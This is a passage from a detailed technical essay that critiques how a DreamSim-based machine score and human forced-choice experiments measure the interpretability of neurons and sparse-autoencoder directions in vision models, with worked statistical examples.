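The upward bias is large when units differ little and shrinks as they differ more. The published 0.82 appears in the first row, where the measured scores have a spread of only 0.10. But the true ceiling in that row is 0.70, and the machine score could not have reached 0.80. A spread of 0.10 is also hard to reconcile with the pilot study, or with a plot of the human scores whose axis runs from 0.3 to 1.0. So the published figure probably does not come from this version either.

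Simulating two sets of human scores and correlating them with each other gives nearly the right number, 0.83 at a spread of 0.15. This estimates how well one crowd of 30 people would predict the answers of another. It is useful but not a ceiling, because a predictor without noise would do better than a second noisy crowd. It is a guess that Zimmermann and colleagues used this calculation, and their code could confirm or rule it out.

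The ceiling of 0.89 may also be too high. The formula treats the 30 answers as independent, but they come from only ten trials, each answered by three people. If some trials are harder than others, three answers to the same trial carry less information about the unit than answers to three different trials. The machine score averages over 20 trials, so it cannot reflect how hard the particular ten that people saw happened to be.

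If the share of correct answers varies between a unit's trials with a standard deviation of 0.2, the standard error for a unit with a true score of 0.8 rises from 0.07 to 0.09. With a measured spread of 0.15, the ceiling then drops to 0.82, which matches the published figure, presumably by coincidence. IMI includes the individual trials, so anyone could check this assumption by measuring how much they vary.

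The ceiling is therefore probably between 0.82 and 0.89. Dividing the observed correlation by the ceiling estimates how well the machine score would correlate with noise-free human scores. The result is between 0.90 and 0.98, so the machine score accounts for 81% to 95% of the real variance between units. Even 81% would be a good result for a formula with one fitted constant.

Zimmermann and colleagues warn that the score is so close to the ceiling that researchers may need more human answers before they can tell whether a new version is better. If the ceiling is nearer 0.89, though, they can do a good deal with the data they have, because 767 units are enough to clearly detect an improvement to a correlation of 0.85.

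More answers would raise the ceiling in any case, from 0.89 to 0.96 in the example if each unit had 100 independent answers instead of 30. A better statistical method could reduce the number of extra answers needed. *Beyond Top Activations*, a paper on crowdsourced evaluation of automated interpretability, describes a Bayesian method of combining ratings that needs about a third as many ratings per input to overcome the noise. The method was built for a different kind of rating, so the saving might differ for the forced-choice task.

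### Pooling nine models

The correlation of 0.80 pools the units of all nine models, which can inflate it. If one model has high machine and human scores and another has low scores on both, the pooled scores will correlate even if the machine score cannot rank the units within either model.

The size of this effect depends on how much the models' averages differ, and in the standard task they differ little. If the nine averages have a standard deviation of 0.03, and the units within a model have one of 0.15, differences between models account for only about 4% of the total variance. Assuming that machine scores vary about as much as human ones, a pooled correlation of 0.80 would mean a correlation of about 0.79 within a typical model.

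Pooling would inflate the correlation more if the data included the harder versions of the task, whose averages are much lower. Zimmermann and colleagues say that they plotted every unit in IMI, which doesn't settle whether those versions are included. If the averages of all conditions had a standard deviation of 0.08, the correlation within a condition would be about 0.75. Pooling therefore adds at most a few hundredths to the correlation.

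This estimate is for a typical model, and the correlation could be much higher or lower for particular models. Neither the paper nor the text of its interactive plots gives correlations within models, but they would be easy to compute because IMI is public. With about 84 units per model, a correlation near 0.8 has a standard error of about 0.04. That is precise enough to show, for example, whether the machine score works much better for convolutional networks than for vision transformers.

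Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel released IMI without fixed training and test sets, because a measure meant for one model needs a different test from one meant to work for new models. A correlation over pooled units does not directly test either use.

IMI cannot show how well the machine score ranks units within a single layer, because the researchers drew a random layer for each unit, so most layers supplied only a few. Comparisons within a layer are common, for example to test whether a set of directions found in a layer is easier to understand than the layer's original units.

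### Units chosen by their machine scores

All the correlations so far use IMI, which Zimmermann and colleagues also used in designing the score. They fitted the constant to 5% of IMI's units and compared the three similarity models on all of them. The risk of overfitting is small, but computing machine scores first and collecting human answers afterwards is a more convincing test.

Zimmermann and colleagues computed machine scores for all units in GoogLeNet and ResNet-50, set aside those that people had already rated, and picked the 42 highest-scoring and 42 lowest-scoring of the rest in each network. The highest-scoring units had an average machine score of 0.99 in both networks, while the lowest-scoring averaged 0.63 in GoogLeNet and 0.59 in ResNet-50. The researchers then recruited 236 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk to do the standard task on these 168 units, with the same setup as for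 IMI.

In both networks, units with high machine scores had significantly higher human scores than the randomly chosen units in IMI, which in turn scored significantly higher than units with low machine scores, as predicted. Across the new units, Pearson's correlation was 0.85 and Spearman's was 0.81. The average human score of each group was also close to its machine scores, which correlation does not measure.

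This experiment is a good test of prediction. Zimmermann and colleagues selected existing units and predicted how well people would do on them. They call the experiment causal and interventional, which is generous, because they did not change anything about a unit and then observe the effect.

Choosing units from the two ends of the range raises a correlation almost automatically, so the correlation of 0.85 does not mean that the machine score did better here than on IMI. Leaving out the middle makes the units differ more in what the machine score measures, while the noise stays much the same, so the score accounts for a larger share of the differences between units.

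In fact, a correlation of 0.85 could arise even if the machine score said nothing about the order of units inside each group. The two groups have average machine scores of 0.99 and about 0.61, so each lies 0.19 from the midpoint. Suppose the human averages are the same, and the human scores inside each group scatter at random with a standard deviation of 0.12. The expected correlation over both groups is then

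0.19 / √(0.19² + 0.12²) ≈ 0.85.

Spearman's correlation leads to a similar conclusion. If two groups of equal size separate completely but the order within each is random, the correlation is 0.75. Ties raise this figure. If everyone answered every trial correctly for all of the high-scoring units, those units would share one rank, and the separation alone would give a correlation of 0.80. The measured correlation is 0.81, so it may contain hardly any information about the order within the groups.

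Apart from the correlation, the result is important because it shows that the machine score can find the clearest and the most obscure units in a network without human help. GoogLeNet has around 7,000 units, and the researchers picked well under 1% from each end of the ranking. Errors in a score are concentrated at the extremes, because some units get there by being misjudged rather than by being unusually clear or obscure. If many of the top 42 units had been there because of DreamSim's mistakes, people would have done noticeably worse on them than predicted. People's average scores did not move back towards the middle in that way.

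The lowest-scoring units are "obscure" only relative to the others. The human averages were close to the machine scores, so people still chose correctly about six times out of ten for these units, compared with five out of ten by guessing.

The test does not show how well the machine score ranks the units in between, which are the majority. In the 835 models that Zimmermann and colleagues rated, the average machine score lies between about 0.80 and 0.91, so comparisons often involve small gaps. If machine and human scores are on the same scale and the machine's errors follow a bell curve, then with a ceiling of 0.89 the machine score misses a unit's true human score by about 0.06 on average. Of two units with machine scores of 0.85 and 0.90, the second would really be the clearer one roughly three times in four. With a ceiling of 0.82, it would be the clearer one about nine times in ten.

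## Which units the machine score misjudges

The machine score is typically off by about 0.06, but it can be off by much more on particular units. To illustrate its shortcomings, Zimmermann and colleagues picked eight units from IMI whose machine and human scores disagree. The machine score is too high for four of them and too low for the other four.

| Machine score | Model | Position of the unit | Unit number |
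|---|---|---|---|
| Too high | CLIP ViT-B/32 | 4th of 12 transformer blocks | 573 |
| Too high | DenseNet-201 | 3rd of 4 blocks, layer 10 of 48 | 138 |
| Too high | DenseNet-201 | 3rd of 4 blocks, layer 29 of 48 | 39 |
| Too high | DenseNet-201 | 3rd of 4 blocks, layer 35 of 48 | 123 |
| Too low | CLIP ResNet-50 | last of 4 stages | 430 |
| Too low | DenseNet-201 | 3rd of 4 blocks, layer 48 of 48 | 21 |
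| Too low | DenseNet-201 | 3rd of 4 blocks, layer 48 of 48 | 1369 |
| Too low | ViT-B/32 | 1st of 12 transformer blocks | 358 |

For each unit, the researchers show the 20 photographs that activate it most and the 20 that activate it least. They do not comment on what the photographs have in common or what might have made the score inaccurate. A reader could not reconstruct the trials from these photographs, which include only one of the nine positive explanation images in each trial and none of the positive queries.

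The researchers also do not say how they chose the eight units, and they did not analyse the errors systematically. Their interactive plot of all the units in IMI shows where machine and human scores disagree, but not why.

Five of the eight examples come from DenseNet-201, a convolutional network in which each layer receives the outputs of all earlier layers in its block. If misjudged units were equally common in all nine models and the researchers had picked eight at random, the chance of any one model supplying five or more would be below 1%. The score may be less reliable for DenseNet-201 than for the other models, although the researchers may have preferred these pictures. The score is too high for some of this network's units and too low for others, so adding or subtracting a constant for the whole model would not correct the errors.

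### Noise in the examples

Some of the disagreement must come from noise in the human scores. A human score based on 30 answers has a standard error of about 0.07, slightly more than the machine score's typical error of 0.06. On these figures, that noise accounts for more than half of the squared gap between the two scores.

Noise in the human scores matters most for the largest gaps, because units whose human scores are off by chance are more likely to be among them. Suppose a unit's machine score is 0.30 higher than its human score. If the machine's errors and the noise in human scores both follow a bell curve, noise should account for about 0.17 of this gap. A new group of 30 people would then probably score the unit about 0.17 higher than the first group did, shrinking the gap to about 0.13.

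However, the machine's errors may not follow a bell curve. If the score is nearly right for most units and badly wrong for a few, the largest gaps are mostly real. Collecting more answers for these eight units would take little effort and would show whether their gaps are real.

The score's formula and what is known about DreamSim give some reasons to expect real errors, but these reasons are inferences that Zimmermann and colleagues have not tested.

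### Units that respond to several things

The clearest case is a polysemantic unit, such as Klindt and colleagues' example of a neuron that responds to both cars and cats. Suppose five of its nine positive explanation images show cats, four show cars, and the correct query image shows a car. DreamSim gives this query a similarity of 0.7 to each of the four cars and 0.2 to every other image. The wrong query shows something unrelated, such as a bowl of soup, and has a similarity of 0.2 to every image.

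A person would almost always get this right, because the car matches four of the positive images and the soup matches none. The machine score first averages the similarities between the car and the positive images:

s(q⁺, E⁺) = (4 × 0.7 + 5 × 0.2) / 9 ≈ 0.42

The car's similarity to the negative images is 0.2, so its difference is 0.22. The soup's difference is zero because it is equally unlike both sets. The margin is therefore 0.22, and the probability of a correct choice is σ(0.22/0.16), or about 0.80.

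If the score used only the closest image in each set, the car would have a similarity of 0.7 to the positive set. The margin would be 0.5 and the probability about 0.96. That is also what the averaging formula gives when all nine positive images show cars. With averaging, the probability depends on how many of the nine positive images show the same kind of thing as the query:

| Positive images that match the query | Average similarity to the positive set | Margin | Probability of a correct choice |
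|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.96 |
| 5 | 0.48 | 0.28 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 0.42 | 0.22 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.37 | 0.17 | 0.74 |
| 1 | 0.26 | 0.06 | 0.59 |

If cats and cars are as common among the queries as among the explanation images, a unit that responds to both has a machine score of about 0.83. A unit that responds only to cats would score 0.96. People might do equally well on both units.

The way the trials are made can widen this gap. The positive queries always activate the unit less than the positive explanation images do, so if cats activate the unit a little more strongly than cars, cars will be more common among the queries than among the explanation images. In an extreme case, every query shows a car but only two of the nine explanation images do. The machine score would then be about 0.67, even though a person could still spot the two cars.

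The score of 0.83 underpredicts how well people do on the task, but scoring mixed units lower helps find units that stand for one thing. Klindt and colleagues call a direction interpretable if it detects a single feature, and their index also gives mixed units lower values.

A single score cannot distinguish a unit with two clear meanings from one with a single vague meaning, since either could score 0.8. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) rates "clarity" and "polysemanticity" separately. Clarity is how easy it is to see the common theme in a unit's example images, and polysemanticity is whether the images contain several distinct meanings. The researchers ran user studies to check these measures against human perception.

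### When averaging makes the score too high

Using only the closest image would raise the scores of mixed units, but it would make the score more sensitive to chance resemblances. Suppose all nine positive images show cats, the correct query shows a cat, and the wrong query has a similarity of 0.5 to one of the nine. With averaging, this match has little effect and the probability of choosing the correct query is 0.95, but using only the closest image lowers it to 0.78.

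People may also be misled by a query that closely matches only one image, which could explain some of the units that the machine score rates too highly. For example, a unit might respond to stripes, and its nine positive images might include a zebra, a striped shirt, a flag and a market stall with a striped awning. The correct query, a striped deckchair, has a similarity of 0.45 to each of the nine images. The wrong query, a market stall without stripes, has a similarity of 0.6 to the striped stall and 0.2 to each of the other images. Many people would probably choose the wrong query because it obviously matches one of the pictures.

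Averaging gives the correct query a probability of 0.78, assuming its similarity to the negative images is also 0.2. Using only the closest image would give 0.28. If people mistakenly choose the stall, the machine score is too high because, unlike people, it weighs all nine images equally.

A compromise would be to average the similarities of the three closest images in each set. That would give 0.96 for the car in the mixed example and 0.92 for the cat with the stray match. The best number of images to average would have to be chosen using the human answers, and the constant of 0.16 would need refitting. Zimmermann and colleagues wrote their formula to allow any way of combining the nine similarities, but they report results only for the average.

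### Units that respond to a small detail

DreamSim makes one vector for each whole image. If a unit responds to something that takes up little of the image, such as a wristwatch, its positive images may show a businessman, a diver, a kitchen table and a shop window. The watch is the only thing they share, and it contributes little to any of their vectors.

The machine score may be low even if DreamSim ranks the right query first every time. Suppose the query with a watch has a similarity of 0.30 to the positive images, and all other similarities are 0.25. The margin is 0.05, and the probability of a correct choice is only 0.58. If this happened in all 20 trials, a simulated rater that always picked the more probable image would be right every time, but the unit's machine score would be 0.58, close to that of a unit nobody understands. A person who noticed the watches would score near 100%.

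When a unit responds to a small detail such as a watch, people have to find that detail without being told where to look. If they miss it, both scores are low, and the machine score is about right. The machine score is wrong only for details that are small in the image but easy for people to spot, such as faces or lettering.

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel could not predict human scores from how concentrated a unit's response is, which suggests that people do about as well with concentrated responses as with spread-out ones. If DreamSim does worse with concentrated responses, the gap between machine and human scores should grow as responses become more concentrated. Anyone could test this with IMI, at least for the convolutional models. The test would be imperfect because a concentrated response can also come from one part of a large object.

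Further evidence comes from *Generating metamers of human scene understanding* (2026), which generated scenes from the parts of a photograph that a viewer had looked at, then asked whether the generated scene was the same as the original. Viewers were more likely to answer "same" when the DreamSim distance between the two images was small. DreamSim gave the clearest evidence of the high-level similarity measures tested. CLIP gave a similar result only when the scene was generated from the viewer's own fixation points, not from random ones.

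This supports using DreamSim to measure whether two whole scenes look the same to people. But a unit's explanation images do not have to look alike as whole scenes, and those for the watch unit do not.

### Units that respond to backgrounds or colours

The best-documented bias of DreamSim is its preference for foreground objects, which showed up when Fu and colleagues altered parts of their test images.

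They found the same preference in 10,000 random triplets of everyday photographs from MS-COCO, where annotators have labelled both objects, such as dogs and chairs, and background materials, such as grass and sky. The researchers used these labels to calculate how much of each image each category covers, then tested how well this predicts which of two images a model rates as more similar to a third. Object coverage predicted DreamSim's choices better than the other models' choices, and background coverage predicted DreamSim's choices less well. The presence of people was the best predictor among the individual categories.

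A unit that responds to grass will probably get too low a machine score if its positive images show a cow, a golfer and a picnic. The score could also be too high. If most of a unit's positive images happen to include people, DreamSim may give a high similarity to any query image that includes a person, while human raters look for something more specific and choose wrongly.

This bias may not lead to errors, because people may share it. Fu and colleagues compared DreamSim's choices on altered images with its own choices on the originals, and noted that people may be sensitive to different things. The bias would explain a gap between machine and human scores only if DreamSim neglects backgrounds more than people do in the forced-choice task. That is plausible, since raters see nine positive images side by side and can notice that they all contain grass.

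The evidence on colour is mixed. Similarity in colour predicts DreamSim's choices less well than those of LPIPS and DISTS, but better than those of DINO and OpenCLIP, two of the models Fu and colleagues built it from. Zimmermann and colleagues also found that the units of an untrained ResNet-50 score above chance and, judging by their explanation images, depend heavily on colour. The machine score can therefore reflect colour, though perhaps not as well as people's judgements do when the objects differ.

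The underestimated unit in the first block of ViT-B/32 may be an example, because units this early in a network tend to respond to colours and textures, but its position is only weak evidence.

### Units that respond to an abstract idea

Some units may respond to things that belong together without looking alike. For example, the positive images of a unit for medicine might show a stethoscope, a hospital bed, an ambulance and pill bottles. If the queries are a syringe and a fountain pen, most people would choose the syringe. But the syringe and the pen look about equally like the positive images, so a measure of visual similarity would give the syringe a probability not far above 0.5.

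DreamSim measures more than visual likeness, since two of its three component models learned to match images with captions. But the way Fu and colleagues tuned it may have weakened this ability. Tuning lowered the models' agreement with people on THINGS, a dataset of human judgements about which of three objects from different categories is the odd one out, while it raised agreement on a dataset of small distortions such as blur and noise.

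Fu and colleagues conclude that people pay more attention to appearance than to category when they judge automatically. But the forced-choice task gives raters time to think about what the nine images have in common, such as the link between a stethoscope and an ambulance. The tuning data were designed to leave out this kind of reasoning.

The loss seems to be limited, because DreamSim still recognises categories well. Fu and colleagues had it classify photographs by finding the most similar labelled images. It beat all the other models they tested on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of household objects in unusual positions, and did about as well as DINO on a subset of ImageNet. The score should therefore judge a unit that responds to chairs of all shapes fairly well, and its errors should mostly involve units whose images share a theme but not a category.

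Such units are more likely in later layers, and perhaps in models trained on captions. The underestimated unit in the last stage of CLIP ResNet-50 fits this description, but so would many units that the score gets right. To test whether tuning contributes to the errors, one could recompute the machine scores with the untuned versions of the same three models, which agreed with people on 90.8% of Fu and colleagues' triplets, compared with 96.2% after tuning. If the untuned versions predicted human scores better in the later layers, the tuning would have caused at least some of the errors there.

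## Whether passing the forced-choice task shows that a unit is understood

The errors discussed so far are disagreements between the machine score and human answers. A score that matched those answers perfectly could still be misleading, because people may be able to pass the forced-choice task without understanding the unit. Colin and colleagues tested this in an experiment.

### Choosing by elimination

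Their example is a trial from the IMI study. The negative images make it obvious that the unit does not respond to corn, so a participant who sees corn in one query image can correctly choose the other. But the positive images have no common theme that is easy to put into words, so the participant can answer correctly without being able to say what the unit responds to.

Zimmermann and colleagues mention this strategy in their description of the task. Borowski and colleagues had already found that people do better with more images and with negative images as well as positive ones. Participants chose correctly in 73% of trials with a single positive photograph and in 91% with nine positive and nine negative photographs. Three of them said afterwards that the negative images had been important to their decisions. When the researchers went through the units one at a time, they were often surprised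 that people had found the right answer and could not explain it, though elimination may be part of the explanation.

Someone who answers by elimination knows which photographs push a unit lowest. This is arguably a kind of understanding, but it is seldom what researchers want to know. In many convolutional networks, the next step of the computation replaces negative values with zero, so how far below zero corn pushes a unit makes no difference to the rest of the network.

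### The control experiment

To measure how well people can do by elimination alone, Colin and colleagues repeated the task for two of the nine IMI models, ResNet-50 and the vision transformer ViT-B/32. They replaced the strongly activating photographs with photographs from the middle of each unit's ranking, around place 25,000 of 50,000, which should show almost nothing about what the unit responds to. If the task measured only understanding, participants would have scored 50%.

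| Model | Participants | Trials | Correct answers | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 62 | 2,480 | 60.0% | 58.1% to 62.0% |
| ViT-B/32 | 46 | 1,840 | 53.6% | 51.3% to 55.9% |

Both results are above chance. In the earlier experiment by Borowski and her colleagues, people who saw only the two queries scored close to 50%, so the extra accuracy most likely comes from the negative images.

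The intervals treat all answers as independent, although many answers concern the same unit. Elimination probably works well for some units and not at all for others. If the true share of correct answers varies between units with a standard deviation of 0.15, and each model supplied about 80 units, the standard error for ViT-B/32 rises from 1.2 to 2.0 percentage points. Its 53.6% is then less than two standard errors above chance. The result for ResNet-50 would still be well over two standard errors above chance.

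The control measures how well people can do by elimination alone. In an ordinary trial they may not need elimination, because the positive images are often enough to answer. However, participants in the control saw nine unhelpful photographs in place of the positive images, and probably spent some effort trying to match the queries to them. Elimination might work better without that distraction.

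### Whether the baselines can be subtracted

In the IMI study, people scored 83% on ResNet-50 and 80% on ViT-B/32, which made ResNet-50 look slightly easier to understand. Colin and colleagues instead subtract each model's baseline from its score. ResNet-50 is then 23 points above its baseline of 60.0%, and ViT-B/32 is about 27 points above its baseline of 53.6%, so the order reverses. They conclude that raw accuracy cannot be used to compare models.

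Subtracting the baseline is correct only if no trial can be solved both by recognition and by elimination. Many trials probably can be, including the one with the terrier and the sailing boat. Someone who would have recognised the fur anyway gains nothing from elimination, so subtracting the whole baseline takes away too much.

Suppose people can solve a share r of a model's trials by recognition and a share e by elimination, and guess when neither works. Accuracy in the control should then be 50% plus half of e, so e is 20% for ResNet-50 and 7.2% for ViT-B/32. Accuracy in the ordinary task should be 50% plus half of the share that people can solve in at least one way, so this share is 66% for ResNet-50 and 60% for ViT-B/32. The value of r depends on how often both ways work in the same trial.

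| Assumption | r for ResNet-50 | r for ViT-B/32 |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition and elimination never work in the same trial | 46% | 53% |
| They overlap as often as chance would have it | 57.5% | 56.9% |
| Recognition works wherever elimination does | 66% | 60% |

The first row is equivalent to subtracting the baselines and puts ViT-B/32 ahead. The second row comes from setting the share solved in at least one way to 1 − (1 − r)(1 − e) and gives a tie. In the last row, elimination never helps anyone in the ordinary task, so the original order stands.

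Sampling error could also explain the reversal. The two corrected scores differ by 3 to 4 points, and the standard error of that difference would be about 1.9 points even if all answers were independent. The evidence therefore does not establish that ViT-B/32 is the more interpretable of the two. It does support the more general warning, because the baselines differ by 6.4 points and the uncorrected scores differ by only three.

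Comparing the two experiments unit by unit would show how much recognition and elimination overlap. If people score highly anyway on most of the units they solve by elimination, the overlap is large and the correction should be small.

### The same shortcut in the machine score

The machine score rewards elimination too, as in the trial with the terrier and the boat. Regrouping the four similarities in the margin by explanation set shows by how much:

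margin = [s(q⁺, E⁺) − s(q⁻, E⁺)] + [s(q⁻, E⁻) − s(q⁺, E⁻)]

The first bracket, the recognition part, is large if the correct query resembles the positive images more than the wrong query does. The second bracket, the elimination part, is large if the wrong query resembles the negative images more than the correct query does. The formula weights both parts equally.

Suppose the positive images carry no information, so that both queries have a similarity of 0.30 to them. The recognition part is then zero. If the correct query has a similarity of 0.25 to the negative images and the wrong query has one of 0.45, the elimination part is 0.20, and the probability is σ(0.20/0.16), or about 0.78. The terrier trial can serve as a comparison:

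| Trial | Recognition part | Elimination part | Probability of a correct choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrier and sailing boat | 0.23 | 0.10 | 0.89 |
| The same trial without negative images | 0.23 | 0 | 0.81 |
| Uninformative positive images | 0 | 0.20 | 0.78 |

If all 20 trials looked like the last row, the unit would score 0.78 even though its positive images showed nothing in common. The units Zimmermann and colleagues picked as the hardest in GoogLeNet and ResNet-50 averaged about 0.6, so a search for hard-to-understand units would miss this one.

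Much smaller differences in similarity can reproduce people's results in the control. An elimination part of 0.065 gives a probability of 0.60, matching the result for ResNet-50, and one of 0.023 gives 0.536, matching the result for ViT-B/32.

In the formula, recognition and elimination add up inside the sigmoid, so they add on the scale of log-odds (the logarithm of the odds of being right). Applying the same rule to the human results, by subtracting the baselines on this scale, leaves an accuracy of about 76.5% for ResNet-50 and 77.6% for ViT-B/32, which is again close to a tie.

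The high correlation between machine and human scores is evidence that the machine score reproduces how people perform in the experiment, including any shortcuts they take, so it does not answer this objection. People use elimination, and a formula that also rewards elimination should agree with them better than one that does not.

The control would be easy to run on the machine score. For each unit, one would replace the nine positive images with photographs from the middle of its ranking, keep the negative images and the queries, and compute the score as usual. The pass that finds a unit's extreme images also finds its middle ones, and the DreamSim vectors are already stored. Neither Zimmermann and colleagues nor Colin and colleagues report this test.

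Researchers could first check whether the machine's baselines are near 0.60 for ResNet-50 and 0.54 for ViT-B/32. If they are, the formula reproduces human elimination fairly well. Higher baselines would mean that it relies on elimination more than people do. Researchers could then give the two parts separate weights and fit both to human answers, using the control's answers to set the weight of the elimination part.

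Such a test would also give every unit its own baseline, which would probably cost too much with human raters. It could leave out elimination by ignoring the negative images, as Klindt and colleagues did in their 2023 simulation. Validating a score based on recognition alone would require human answers from a task without negative images, because the answers in IMI already include whatever people gained by elimination.

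### Only the extremes

Even without elimination, the task would test only the two ends of a unit's range, a caveat that Borowski and colleagues list. They also mention the criticism that explaining units by extreme images may leave out features that raise the activation to, say, 70% of its maximum.

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel's harder versions of the task show that people's understanding of a unit declines quickly when the query photographs activate it less strongly. They tested ResNet-50 and a ResNet-50 trained with captions, keeping the explanation images the same but taking the queries from the 99th, 95th or 85th percentile of the unit's activations. In a ranking of 1.28 million photographs, the 99th percentile is around place 12,800, whereas the positive queries of the standard task occupy places 181 to 200. Accuracy fell sharply even at the 99th percentile, where it was close to chance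 with synthetic explanation images.

Scores fell for nearly all units, but by different amounts, and a unit's score in the standard task did not reliably predict the size of its drop. A stricter score would therefore rank the units differently, so the standard score is not just a more lenient version of it.

The harder task would be unfair if a unit behaved one way at the very top of its range and another way below, because the explanation images would then show the wrong behaviour. The researchers considered this possibility. They found that activations have a single peak and taper off smoothly, and concluded that the queries come from the same regime as the explanation images. However, a smooth distribution of activations does not guarantee that the photographs across the range have the same content. A fur unit might also respond moderately to dry grass and woollen carpets, and its distribution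 of activations would not reveal this. If so, the description "responds to fur" is correct for the top few hundred photographs but incomplete for the rest, and it is fair for the harder task to penalise it.

Making the queries less extreme also makes elimination harder, because the wrong query then looks less like the negative images. So the fall in accuracy does not show whether people had been relying on recognition or elimination.

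Zimmermann and colleagues also computed a harder version of the machine score for their 835 models, using queries from the 2nd and 98th percentiles. The scores are much lower, and their plot runs from 0.40 to 0.80, compared with 0.6 to 1.0 for the standard version. Among the nine IMI models, GoogLeNet remains at the top, and ConvNeXt-B and the two vision transformers remain at the bottom. The paper does not compare the two versions unit by unit, so we can't tell whether the machine score reorders units as human answers do when the task gets harder.

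### Pointing and describing

Colin and colleagues propose two other tasks, neither of which has a wrong option to eliminate. In both, participants see a synthetic image, nine strongly activating photographs and a heatmap for each photograph showing where the unit responds, but no negative images. In the *localizability* task, participants click where they expect the unit to respond in a new photograph. In the *semanticity* task, they write a short description of what the unit responds to and rate their confidence from 1 to 5.

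The units in this study are directions found by sparse autoencoders, rather than neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that re-expresses a layer's activations as many rarely active directions, in the hope that each direction stands for one concept. The researchers trained one on the last representation of each of six vision transformers, and obtained 3,840 directions for the smallest and 7,680 for each of the others. To choose comparable directions, they took 559 photographs, one for each broad class of object in ImageNet, and selected the three directions that mattered most to each model's prediction for each photograph. This gave each model 1,677 trials and between 545 and 1,305 different directions. About 440 people took part through Prolific, a recruitment site, and 377 passed the quality checks.

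To score a click, the researchers find its percentile p among all the pixels of the heatmap, from 0 for the coldest pixel to 1 for the hottest. They also find the percentile m of the heatmap's average value. The score is

0.5 × p / m if p is below m, and 0.5 + 0.5 × (p − m) / (1 − m) otherwise.

If m is 0.7, a click at the 91st percentile scores 0.85, and a click at the 35th percentile scores 0.25. A click on a pixel of average heat always scores 0.5, which the researchers call chance.

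However, random clicks score 0.5 on average only if the average value is also the median. A random click is equally likely to land at any percentile, so its expected score is 0.75 − 0.5 × m. If the unit responds in one small hot spot, most pixels are colder than average, so m is above 0.5 and random clicks score less than 0.5. At m = 0.7, they average 0.40. The chance level on the new scale therefore differs between units, which is a milder form of the problem that the researchers found in the forced-choice task.

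Real participants who do not understand the unit would probably click on the main object rather than at random. The selected directions often respond there because they matter most for classifying the photograph. A control with uninformative explanation images, like the one for the forced-choice task, would show how well this strategy can score. The researchers do not report one for localizability.

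The semanticity task has two scores. *Plausibility* measures how well a description fits the photographs. The researchers crop each of the nine photographs around the point of strongest response and use CLIP to measure how similar the description is to the crops. Scores run from 0.13 to 0.35, and descriptions paired with crops from another unit average 0.19. *Agreement* measures how similar different people's descriptions of the same unit are.

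| Model | Training images | Localizability | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S/16 | labelled | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B/16 | labelled | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | unlabelled | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | unlabelled | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | captioned | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | captioned | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

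ViT-B/16, which learned to classify labelled images, scores higher than all four models of the same size that learned from unlabelled or captioned images, and the researchers found no correlation between interpretability and accuracy. Participants who were shown DINOv2's units were the most confident, but they did worst at pointing and agreed least in their descriptions, so it is not enough to ask people whether they understand a unit.

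The three measures rank the models similarly, with correlations between 0.80 and 0.84. The researchers take this as a sign that the measures reflect a stable property of the models rather than an artefact of one task. That is reasonable, but the comparison includes only six models, and one of the three correlations just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance.

Scores on each of the new tasks also depend on a method or model other than the network being tested. For localizability, it is the method that makes the heatmaps. When the researchers scored the same clicks against heatmaps from another method, every model lost between 6 and 14 points, and the rank correlation with the original order was 0.71, which is not significant for six models. For plausibility, it is CLIP, which is also one of the models under test. When BLIP, another model that relates images to text, does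 the scoring instead, CLIP's own score drops from just above DINOv2's to well below it (0.316 against 0.372). ViT-B/16 still beats the other models of its size with every heatmap method and scoring model the researchers tried.

A plausible description may also be wrong about the unit, because the researchers compare it with photographs that the participant has already seen, not with the unit's response to new ones. Someone who looks at nine photographs of dogs and writes "dogs" will do well, even if the unit also responds strongly to wolves, sheep and rugs. The forced-choice task at least requires a prediction about a new image. So does localizability, but it tests only where in the image the unit responds. Both new tasks also show people only strongly activating images, so the objection about extremes applies to them too.

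Localizability scores may be too low for some units that people understand. For example, a unit that responds to an overall blue tint is easy to describe but impossible to point at. Among the six models, those whose directions respond in confined regions score higher on localizability, with a rank correlation of 0.91, and the researchers suggest training for this property. But these models also score higher on plausibility and agreement, which do not require pointing, so the pointing task alone cannot explain the pattern. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel found no such link in the IMI data. The two studies differ in their tasks, models and kinds of unit, and it is not yet known which of these differences is responsible.

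### Neurons and dictionary directions

Colin and colleagues have a separate objection to rating neurons. Networks seem to represent more features than they have neurons by spreading each feature over several neurons, which is called superposition. Single neurons are then polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated features. If some models do this more than others, low scores for neurons may reflect how a model distributes its features across neurons rather than how understandable the features are.

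In *Choosing the Right Basis for Interpretability* (2024), Colin, Goetschalckx and several co-authors used a task similar to the forced-choice task to compare neurons in convolutional networks with dictionary directions, the kind that a sparse autoencoder finds. According to the 2026 paper's summary, they showed that rating neurons can hide differences between models, because superposition does not affect all models equally.

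Zimmermann and colleagues used the machine score to make the same comparison in two layers. They saw no strong benefit from dictionary directions in a layer of GoogLeNet, whose channels already scored well, but a clear gain in a less interpretable layer of ResNet-50. Comparing total scores may understate the advantage of dictionary directions, because elimination can raise the scores of channels more. A rarely active direction has an activation at or near zero for most photographs, so its "lowest" photographs are nearly arbitrary and share no theme, and elimination should add little to its score. Elimination adds more to the score of a channel whose lowest photographs do share a theme.

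The bias could also go in the opposite direction if many photographs are tied at exactly zero. ImageNet's training photographs are sorted by class, so software that breaks ties by file order might pick negative images and wrong queries from the same few classes. The wrong queries would then be trivial to eliminate. Anyone who scores dictionary directions should break ties at random.

### The case for keeping the task

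Klindt and colleagues give a pragmatic reason for measuring interpretability by human performance. Attempts to find necessary and sufficient conditions for everyday categories have repeatedly failed, so they measure human judgement instead of trying to define which units are interpretable. This is a good reason to ask people, but not a reason to choose the forced-choice task over other measures of human judgement, such as pointing and describing, which may give different results.

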